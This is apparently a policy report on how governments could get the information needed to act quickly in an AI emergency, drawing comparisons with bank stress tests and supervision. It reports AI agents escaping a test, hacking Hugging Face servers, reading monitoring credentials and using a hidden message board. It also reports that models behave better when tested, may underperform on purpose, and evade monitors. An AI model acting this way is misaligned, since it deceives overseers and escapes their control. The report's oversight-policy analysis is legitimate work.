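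The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers seven days to report incidents and certain capabilities, including a model's ability to speed up cyberattacks, weapons development or AI research itself. Developers would also have to report near misses, in which they avoided serious harm only by luck and not because of their own safeguards. Supervisors value such reports because they arrive before serious harm has occurred.

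In return, the government could not use a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. This resembles the secrecy banks get, and it should make honest reporting easier. The bill allows officials to use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, so they could probably rely on it for an emergency order if another law gave them the power to issue one. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the bill went to a House committee on 25 June.

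### Power without information

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the clearest example of an emergency power without the information needed to use it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include a loss of control, interference with a shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. But the Act would require no regular reports from developers, and would give them 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary could issue subpoenas in the meantime, but these are a slow way to learn about an incident that has just happened. The Secretary could also inspect a developer's premises after an order, to check that it had complied.

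A second problem is that the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which became public days before sponsors introduced the bill, according to Roll Call. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped. A lawyer for the Secretary would argue that the test ended once they left the controlled environment. That may well be right, but it would be better to settle the question before an emergency. The bill applies to technology that a company offers to others, so it could also exclude a purely internal model. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says that, as written, the bill would not affect open-weight models.

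Lieu, the bill's sponsor, argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". The bill sets some procedure in advance by requiring companies to build the means to shut a model down and by offering milder steps than a full shutdown. The milder steps would help even a poorly informed official, because mistakenly slowing a model down does less harm than mistakenly switching it off. Representative Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's co-sponsor, also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. If Congress passed both, the government would have a report within seven days and the power to act on it. But the reports would go to Commerce and the power would belong to Homeland Security, so the two departments would have to work out how to share the information.

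The Senate draft may matter more than any of these. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that people following the talks thought it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating it. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of models judged unsafe. The senators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests, which would determine whether officials knew anything about a model before using that power. The power to block releases also wouldn't cover a model already in use inside a company.

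In June, Anthropic called for compulsory independent testing and for a legal power to block or delay dangerous models, according to Quartz (2026). Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* also recommended that developers publish regular reports on their overall risks. Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it could show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. This requirement would protect companies from hasty officials, and it would also make advance information more valuable, because officials would have to persuade a judge.

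### A weekend decision under today's rules

Suppose that on the morning of Friday, 8 January 2027, a developer discovers that one of its unreleased models has escaped from a test and is running on other companies' computers. Nobody is hurt. No federal rule would require the company to tell Washington, that weekend or later. Its other duties would depend on details that its lawyers might still be debating on Sunday:

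- **California:** Probably no report, because nobody is hurt, unless the model deceived the developer in the way the law describes.
- **New York:** A report by Monday morning, if the event meets the law's definition.
- **The EU:** A report by Wednesday, 13 January, if the developer has signed the code and the rules cover the unreleased model at all.

Not all of the pending bills would help. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit would also run out on Monday morning, and by then officials dealing with a failed bank would have had to decide. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the company until Friday, 15 January, unless the Commerce Department demanded faster reports of imminent harm. The Kill Switch Act would give it until Saturday, 23 January. Each of these periods starts only when the developer knows or believes that something reportable has happened, which can take time. In July OpenAI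 took more than a week to recognize its own agents.

One of the victims might call the FBI, as Hugging Face did. Federal officials would then check what they already had on the developer. The NSA might have cyber test results for the developer's last public model, and CAISI might have some experience testing it, but neither agency would necessarily have seen the model that escaped. The most relevant document could be a summary of internal risks held in Sacramento, up to three months old and perhaps written before the model existed.

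Officials would have to ask the company. Breaking into computers is a crime, so the FBI could seek a subpoena or a warrant, and the June executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize intrusions that involve AI agents. But an investigator's first concern is who broke the law, while officials deciding whether to suspend a model need to know how many copies are running, what the model can do, and whether the developer can still stop it. No current federal rule entitles them to those answers by Sunday night.

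Government officials might not know whom to call, either. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to give the Commerce Department the names and contact details of three people, the first of whom would be responsible for answering the department's inquiries. This modest requirement would cost almost nothing, and Congress could pass it without settling any of the harder arguments.

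## Can AI developers be tested in advance as banks are stress-tested?

The officials on that January weekend would have an easier decision if they already had recent test results showing how much harm the escaped model could do. Bank stress tests give supervisors similar information about loan losses. Officials can use the results because each test starts from a specified scenario, estimates its effect in dollars, and compares the outcome with a threshold known in advance.

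Most of the AI tests most similar to bank stress tests lack at least one of these links. The exception is an emergency exercise, but it measures how fast people respond, not how much harm a model could do.

| Test | Bad scenario | Unit of the result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank stress test | A severe recession | Dollars of loss and remaining capital | Set by regulation |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | An attack, such as making a biological weapon | How much more often people succeed with the model's help | Each developer sets its own |
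| Safeguard test | An attempt to get past a safeguard | Share of attempts that the safeguard catches | None agreed |
| Emergency exercise | An escape or attack, acted out | Hours until officials have an answer | The deadline for the decision |
| Time horizon | None | Hours of skilled human work | None agreed |
| Perplexity | None | How well the model predicts text | Proposed in November 2026 |

### From a model's abilities to actual harm

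Dangerous-capability evaluations come closest to starting from a scenario. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes one kind, the threat simulation. Novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. Some developers also name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons.

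Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed without the model and 15 percent with it. To estimate deaths from those figures, officials would also need to know how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, and how closely the simulation resembles the real task. A banker in the same position would know that 8 percent of property loans will go bad but not how much the bank has lent. So even after an alarming result, the Commerce Secretary would not know whether a model had reached the FRONTIER Act's threshold for casualties or damage.

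Safeguard tests have a different gap. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier models, describes one of its experiments in its *Progress Report* (2026). Researchers gave AI agents a second task to pursue alongside an ordinary one, and had another model review the agents' actions and flag any agent pursuing the second task. How often this monitor caught them depended on how strong it was relative to the agents' model. The test gives a clear catch rate, but nobody has agreed how high that rate should be. Catching 99 percent of attempts may be tolerable if agents rarely try and disastrous if they try thousands of times. When the government shut down Fable in June, the two sides spent much of the next 18 days arguing over this kind of threshold.

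An emergency exercise would be easier to grade. Officials could call a developer on a Friday afternoon, describe a hypothetical model escape, ask how many copies of the model were running, and time the answer. They could compare that time with the nine days OpenAI took in July, from the start of the intrusion, to identify its own agents. A drill can also expose serious problems in routine procedures, such as the borrowing arrangements that Silicon Valley Bank never tested in 2022. But a company may answer faster in a drill than in a real emergency, when telling the truth could mean losing a product.

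### Hours as a substitute for dollars

METR's time horizon is the best-known general measure of AI ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled people to do many of the tasks, runs the model on the same ones, and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

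A bank's second billion dollars of losses uses up as much capital as its first. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale like this, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. The length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured in hours of human work, is easy to understand but is not such a scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for an AI as 30-minute ones. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

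The levels are also uncertain, especially for the strongest models. When METR expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Harder tasks help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million.

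The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every set of assumptions tested, but that plausible errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Officials comparing a model with a legal threshold would need the horizon itself.

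Good test scores may also not carry over to ordinary work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Naam compared estimates on METR's scale with results that OpenAI and Google report from their own research work, and found the estimates 33 and 41 times too long at an 80 percent success rate (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026).

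These findings are less reassuring about cyberattacks. METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether the model succeeded. Hacking is similar, because an attacker can tell whether a break-in worked. The scores are therefore probably a better guide to how much harm a model could do by hacking than to how useful it would be as an employee.

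### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that does not depend on choosing the right tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

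Loss = the average of −ln(*p*) over all tokens

Perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower loss.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they can monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone.

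The proposal has an advantage over the thresholds in current law, which count computing operations. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build a stronger model without using more operations, but the improvement would still show up in the model's perplexity. A METR employee made a similar point in a personal comment collected in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

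Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool, and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and pretraining loss does not measure its effects.

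OpenAI's own figures support the first objection, showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 despite almost three years of large improvements. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated from 19 reasoning models with public weights that, among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If leading developers' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

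Perplexity would be simple to game in principle. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. Perplexity can also mislead when no one is gaming it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that it can favor the less accurate of two models because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Comparing companies' scores takes more work, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their average losses are 0.70 and 0.54, so the second model looks much closer to a limit, or well past it. Davidmanheim warns that a simple comparison would be unfair to Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes an easy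 fix, which is to divide both totals by the same number of tokens. Developers would still need a common test passage that none of them had trained on, whereas OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own private code.

Even with those repairs, perplexity would resemble a bank's total assets more than its capital ratio. Regulators use asset size to decide how closely to watch a bank, but they cannot tell from its size whether it could survive a recession. Similarly, very low perplexity could be a reason to examine a model before anyone uses it, but it would not show which disaster to expect or how bad it would be.

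### Why the same model can get different scores

A tester can observe only what a model does with the tools, instructions and time it has. Drawing out its full ability is called elicitation. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. METR then makes about 1,000 runs and checks them for cheating. The effort matters enough that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the tester did not try hard enough, so it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

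Unlike a bank stress test, which cannot cause a recession, a realistic test of a dangerous model can cause the kind of incident it is meant to assess. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

Models may also behave differently because someone is testing them. METR wrote in its 2026 progress report that AI systems typically know when they are in a test, can choose to behave better, and do so. They might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of testing as they improve. A bank's managers can game a stress test, as Silicon Valley Bank's did by choosing easier assumptions, but the bank's loans do not default less often because the Federal Reserve is watching.

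Access to the company can reduce this problem. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it also reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence in the results.

### How fast a score goes out of date

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models' horizon after *t* months is 2^(*t*/3.6) times what it was at the start. The table applies this to the ages of some reports that bank officials use.

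| Age of the result | Comparable report | Growth in the best time horizon since then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A Call Report when it arrives | 21% |
| 69 days | The Treasury's figures on 10 March 2023 | 55% |
| 4 months | A Call Report just before the next one replaces it | 116% |
| 12 months | An annual examination | About tenfold |

Even when Silicon Valley Bank was growing unusually fast, roughly tripling in size between 2019 and 2021, it grew only about 20 percent every four months. A quarterly report on AI abilities would therefore go out of date much faster than one on a bank's size. METR also needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, and it has skipped some models because it lacked staff.

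Perplexity has also been changing quickly recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. Crossing Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI 11 months at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. The acceleration may be partly an artifact of OpenAI's small test passage.

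But this ageing matters most before an emergency. A bank's deposits can change by a quarter in a day, so even last week's liquidity report may be useless during a run. A model's abilities usually change much less over a weekend, unless someone retrains it or gives it better tools. A good test of the exact model that escaped would probably still be useful on Sunday, but officials are more likely to have a test of its predecessor.

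### Wait for better tests, or send in supervisors?

One conclusion is that standing tests are premature. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned in a request for research proposals that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role that governments and companies expect them to play. Many safety policies require specific actions from a developer if its model reaches a certain capability, so they depend on accurate tests. If Congress wrote a pass mark into law now, it would have little evidence for choosing the number, and developers would have a reason to train their models for the test. A pass could also falsely reassure officials in an emergency, as Signature Bank's "satisfactory" rating could have done in March 2023.

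Weak measures could instead make close supervision more necessary. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervision suits fields where regulators are uncertain, because they can build expertise and look for early warnings without setting rigid rules. A supervisor who doubts a score can ask how the testers got it, interview the engineers, and request another test.

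METR's work at Anthropic gives this argument some support. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. So an official with inside access could learn much more than one who reads only the published results. But METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access did not remove the uncertainty.

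Supervisors need good measures too. In March 2023, simply ranking banks by uninsured deposits would have identified the vulnerable ones better than the examiners' ratings did. AI supervisors have no equally informative number. Wills acknowledges that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply, and both problems are likely to be worse when nobody can check a supervisor's judgment against agreed figures.

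The case against a legal pass mark is strong, but it does not rule out regular testing. The 2009 bank stress test took ten weeks, partly because each company kept its records in its own way. Governments could now ask AI developers to run the same tests and report the results in the same format, and decide later which scores, if any, should have legal consequences.

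## What information would a government need in hand to certify an AI emergency within days?

A common set of tests would give officials some information about what a model can do. In an emergency, they would also need to know which model had gone wrong, where it was running and whether an order could stop it.

No US law lists the findings they would have to make, but pending bills such as the FRONTIER Act imply most of them. Officials would also struggle to justify an order that could not reduce the danger. They would therefore need to settle five points:

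1. Which system is involved, and who controls it.
2. What it can do.
3. How far it or its effects have spread.
4. What harm will follow if nobody acts.
5. Whether an action open to the government would reduce that harm.

Officials who apply the systemic risk exception already know which bank has failed, so they argue mainly about the last two points. In an AI emergency, officials might have to establish all five while the developer was still working them out.

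The table lists the information a government could hold in advance for each finding. The intervals are judgments, and they are shorter for facts that change quickly or take little effort to report.

| Finding | Information to hold beforehand | When to update it | Question left for the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system, and who controls it | A register of each developer's strongest models, released or not, with related versions, where they run and who has access; people to call at night | Before a model's first internal use, with a monthly check; test calls every quarter | Is this model on the register, and does the developer still control it? |
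| What it can do | Latest test results, and the tools and safeguards in place during the tests | With each major version or new set of tools | What tools, passwords and computing power did this copy have? |
| How far it has spread | Systems the model can reach; actions it may take without approval; known gaps in monitoring; which logs the developer keeps | Monthly, and after major changes | How many copies are running, where, and have the weights left the company? |
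| What harm follows without action | A log of incidents and near misses; the government's own written scenarios | Incidents within a day; scenarios yearly | What is the model doing now, and what could it reach next? |
| Whether an action would help | Results of shutdown drills; essential services that depend on the model | Drills twice a year; services quarterly | Did the shutdown work, and what else stopped? |

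### Which model, and where is it running?

A government that blames the wrong culprit could make an emergency worse. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the President's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was behind it. If China was responsible, the players considered it an act of war that called for military preparations around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, which they could hardly seek while making those preparations. A few steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centers and protecting critical infrastructure, so officials could take them while they investigated.

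Officials could use a register of models to decide which companies to call and which models to ask about, although it cannot identify an attacker. The register has to include models that no customer will ever use, because the model mostly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype. It should also list related versions, since OpenAI at first overlooked one when it shut that prototype down. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, suggest applying the voluntary process in the June executive order from the moment a company starts using a model internally. That would give officials many of the entries they need. The register would be little help if a criminal group was running a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

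Officials would then have to find out where the model was running. An AI agent consists of a model, which decides what to do next, and an ordinary program, which carries out the decision. The program can run on a hacked computer while the model stays on the developer's servers. In that case the developer can stop the agent by switching off the model. But if the agent has copied the model's weights to computers elsewhere, switching off the original will not stop the copies.

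Counting the copies may also be difficult, because an agent can quickly start and discard temporary machines. Tom's Hardware describes the July attack as thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". According to Axios, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor its security. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, so officials would have to ask whether they could still trust the developer's records.

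Those records can also disappear by accident. OpenAI later explained that when its security team rebuilt the compromised software service in July to repair it, the team cleared the message board the agents had been using. The team did not yet understand what the board was. A rule that developers must copy a compromised system before repairing it would take little effort to follow and might save days of reconstruction.

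The developer can keep the logs, as large banks keep their own records of insured deposits, as long as it can search them within hours. The government does not need to hold them, because they would be enormous and most would be irrelevant.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes another useful record: a list of what a company's AI systems are allowed to do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. An investigator could use the list to decide where to look first. The paper warns that written permissions may not match practice, because staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them.

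### What could it do, and how much harm would follow?

The most useful test results would be for the exact model involved and would list the tools it had and the safeguards in place during testing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) asks developers for a full account of the dangerous-capability tests they ran during training and before release, including who took part. Officials would still need to know what tools and access the escaped copy had, since a model that is good at hacking is more dangerous with a stolen administrator's password.

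Formal tests will miss some of what a developer's staff know. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that President Biden's reporting rules did not require a company to tell the government about an alarming ability it discovered during development but outside a formal safety test. They recommend regular interviews, perhaps monthly, asking researchers at the three to five leading developers which abilities have impressed or worried them most. An interviewer at OpenAI in June 2026 might have heard about the agents' messages, if the researchers had thought them worth mentioning.

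Officials may also need technical help at short notice. Players in the RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues ran wanted the government to be able to analyze an AI model quickly, either with its own staff or through a partnership with AI companies. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to assess the models' behavior. A government could sign contracts with such groups and agree on the terms of access before an emergency.

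The harm finding is the hardest to prepare for, because it is a forecast of what a system will do next. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) offers a possible scale, with warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research or controlled tests. The signs of level 4 include concealment, measurable harm, and a single case that shows three or more of seven indicators. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread.

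An official could use this scale to compare a new incident with earlier ones, but it would not settle the legal question. If an agent lied to its operators, took passwords and avoided a shutdown without hurting anyone, it would show three of the indicators (deception, unauthorized resource acquisition and self-preserving behavior). Officials might put it at level 4 and still have no evidence that it would cause harm on the scale the FRONTIER Act requires.

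Earlier incidents give officials some basis for forecasting how a new one will end. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. An official who had known this in July could have asked how those cases ended. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask every developer how often in the past year an internal model exceeded its authorized limits, and how many of those events the developer disclosed. With these figures, officials could tell whether a new escape was the first of its kind or one of many, though a record of harmless escapes would not prove that the next one would be harmless.

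Officials with better information may also choose milder measures. The RAND players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive and disruptive measures. A developer that can quickly show where its model is and what the model is doing may therefore avoid a broader order. But even with good information, officials would probably have to rely on judgment for much of the forecast, as they did with Citigroup in 2008.

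### Would an order help?

Whether an order would work depends mostly on whether the developer can still control the system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where people could regain control at extremely high cost from cases where they could not regain it at all. If copies are running on computers that nobody can locate, suspending the original may achieve little, and officials would do better to protect the systems those copies might attack. According to Somani and colleagues, containment may also fail if an AI system gains substantial resources before anyone detects it.

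A shutdown drill would show how long a developer takes to stop a model and every related version, and whether its staff can tell that they have succeeded. The developer would have to run at least part of the drill on real systems, because a written plan can omit a server that everyone forgot. The drill should also cover restarting the model, so that officials know how much of the damage from a mistaken shutdown order they could undo.

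A developer can shut a model down without deleting it. OpenAI deactivated its research prototype, encrypted it and restricted access, so researchers could no longer use it casually but investigators could still examine it. An emergency order could require the same steps by default.

Officials also need to know who would suffer from a shutdown. The RAND players worried about the social and economic effects of their emergency measures and wanted to shut down particular systems instead of all of them. A developer cannot trace every use of a popular model, but it could identify large customers such as hospitals, power companies and emergency services. An unreleased model might have no such customers, which would make the decision much easier.

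### Where the proposals differ

Most of these proposals have a purpose other than certifying an emergency over a weekend, so each covers only some of the findings.

| Proposal | Main sources of information | What officials could learn | Main gap in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Interviews, auditors inside companies, a hotline | Abilities and worries that nobody has written down | Staff may not recognize what matters |
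| O'Brien and colleagues | Reports from developers, whistleblowers and outside researchers to one central office | What a model can do, and where its developer trained it | Little about what the model is doing now |
| Somani and colleagues | Shared warning signs, tracking of computing resources, incident reports | Whether people are losing control of a system | No agreed point at which to declare an emergency |
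| Chan and colleagues | Company figures on the automation of AI research | How much developers rely on AI, and how well they oversee it | Many figures lag behind events |
| Covino and colleagues | Reports on internal models and incidents | What has already gone wrong inside companies | Depends on reporting standards that do not yet exist |

The main disagreement is whether to rely on people or documents. Wasil and colleagues would place auditors inside the companies and let them attend meetings. O'Brien and colleagues would start with a standard form that developers send to a coordinating office, which would pass important reports to the agencies responsible for areas such as biological or cyber threats. The July incident supports relying on people, because OpenAI's leaders could not have reported on a form what they did not yet understand. But a duty officer who has never visited the company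 can read a form at 7 p.m. on a Friday, when an auditor may be unreachable.

The proposals are fairly close on trade secrets. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out a model's architecture, training data and training methods, because competitors or foreign governments might steal them. Wasil and colleagues would give auditors privileged access, but only to information relevant to security. None of the five findings normally requires knowing how the model was built.

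The two proposals from 2024 also built on President Biden's reporting rules, which no longer apply. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinating office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies. That estimate, small for a federal program, covered processing reports but not keeping experts on call. Staffing even one desk around the clock takes at least four or five people, since a week has 168 hours.

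Deadlines matter more in an emergency than for the reports O'Brien and colleagues mainly had in mind. They mention two precedents: the 72-hour limit that a 2022 law sets for reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and the one-hour limit for federal agencies to report their own. The one-hour limit is the better model for a weekend decision, at least for a first call to report only which system is involved and whether it is still running.

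### An invented weekend

The following case is invented. At 7 p.m. on Friday, 5 March 2027, an AI developer reports that an unreleased model has acted outside its test environment. The night before, the model's agents used stolen passwords to start programs at a cloud computing provider and on the networks of three other companies. The model's weights have not left the developer, but nobody is sure of that yet. Officials want to decide whether to certify an emergency by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before businesses open on Monday.

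Suppose two governments can legally suspend an AI model, and its developer is honest and cooperative. One government has the information in the table of findings and a right to ask for more, while the other has neither.

| Finding | With information and access | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Which system, and who controls it | Friday, 8 p.m. | Saturday, about noon; related versions unclear |
| What it can do | Friday, midnight | Only the company's own description by Sunday |
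| How far it has spread | First answer Saturday, 8 p.m.; checked by Sunday noon | Partial answer on Sunday evening |
| What harm follows without action | Sunday, 3 p.m., as an informed judgment | Sunday evening, largely as a guess |
| Whether an action would help | Sunday, 3 p.m. | Uncertain on Sunday evening |

**Friday evening.** The prepared government needs about an hour because the company calls a number it has used before, and an official finds the model and two related versions on the register. Without that preparation, the company calls a general hotline. Wasil and colleagues warn that a junior official who receives such a report may not know whom to tell, and a senior one may not see why it matters. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that two exercises revealed a gap in policymakers' understanding of the consequences of losing control of an AI system. Noon on Saturday is a guess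 and may be optimistic, because Amazon's warning in June 2026 reached the right official quickly partly by luck.

By midnight, the prepared officials have read test results from three weeks earlier and asked what tools the agents had. The unprepared officials cannot catch up by Sunday, because METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation. Even a hurried test would require running the model again, which everyone is trying to prevent.

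On Saturday, both governments have to wait while the developer searches its own logs. OpenAI took about a day to connect its agents with Hugging Face after the alert of 19 July, and files held in Washington would not have shortened that search much. If the search here takes about as long, the developer will have a first answer at about 8 p.m.

The prepared government can then call the cloud provider's night contact, and the provider and the three other companies check their records by Sunday noon. Officials without such contacts may spend the evening looking for the right person, and the provider's lawyers may want a court order before they release customer data. Neither government should treat its answer as complete, because OpenAI disclosed four more affected services a week after its first announcement.

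In this case, the company stopped the model and its related versions within three hours in a January drill, and it shuts them down again by 2 a.m. on Saturday. That seems realistic, because Anthropic took less than five hours to shut down two public models in June. Activity from the outside programs then stops, as expected if they depended on the developer's servers. The cloud provider then finds no outgoing transfer large enough to contain the weights.

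The other government's developer would presumably also switch off its model on Friday night, but it might miss a related version, and officials would have no list to check against.

By 3 p.m. on Sunday, the prepared officials know that the model is off, its programs have stopped and the weights have probably not escaped. They might issue a narrow order to keep all three versions off until the company repairs its test environment, or they might decide not to certify an emergency because the danger is no longer imminent.

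The unprepared government could also sign an order by 6 p.m., since the Commerce Department needed only about a day in June. But it would be relying mostly on what the company told it, and officials might suspend all of the company's models to be safe. In this case, having the information in advance improves the order more than it speeds it up. Officials in 2008 also decided no faster about the firms they knew best.

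Preparation would save much more time if a victim reported the attack and nobody knew whose model was responsible, as happened in July. If officials sent technical details to every leading developer on Friday night and each took a day to check its logs, the company responsible might recognize its agents by Saturday night. If no company found a match, officials would have some reason to suspect a model that none of those developers controlled.

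The estimates rest on only a few incidents, and the prepared government would lose much of its advantage if the model's weights had escaped. It would probably find out sooner, but it might learn only that suspending the model would not help.

### A minimum set, and what adds little

If a government could ask for only three things, the best choices would probably be contacts it can reach at night, a register of models and regular shutdown drills. The contacts should include the main cloud providers, as Wasil and colleagues recommend, and officials should occasionally call them unannounced. OpenAI says it is centralizing its incident response, which should make it easier to know whom to call there.

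Three more items would complete a reasonable minimum:

- The latest test results for each model on the register.
- A short log of incidents and near misses, including ones that hurt nobody.
- A duty to preserve evidence and answer officials' questions within hours.

The government should also prepare a draft order and a written plan for who decides. Players in a RAND exercise wanted such a plan in place before the crisis.

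Other items on the usual lists would add little to a decision made over a weekend. Officials do not need training data or methods, and collecting them would create a target for thieves. A company's total computing use is less helpful than the location of the machines running a particular model. Staff surveys about productivity interest researchers but would barely help officials locate an escaped agent.

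Most measures of how much AI research is done by AI would not help a government certify an emergency within days. Chan and colleagues propose 14 such measures and consider four especially suitable for confidential reporting to governments: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. The record of subversion attempts would help in an emergency and belongs in the incident log. The spending share would not help, because it can rise for different reasons. If a developer spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, the share is 75 percent. It might rise next year because AI has replaced researchers or because chips have become more expensive.

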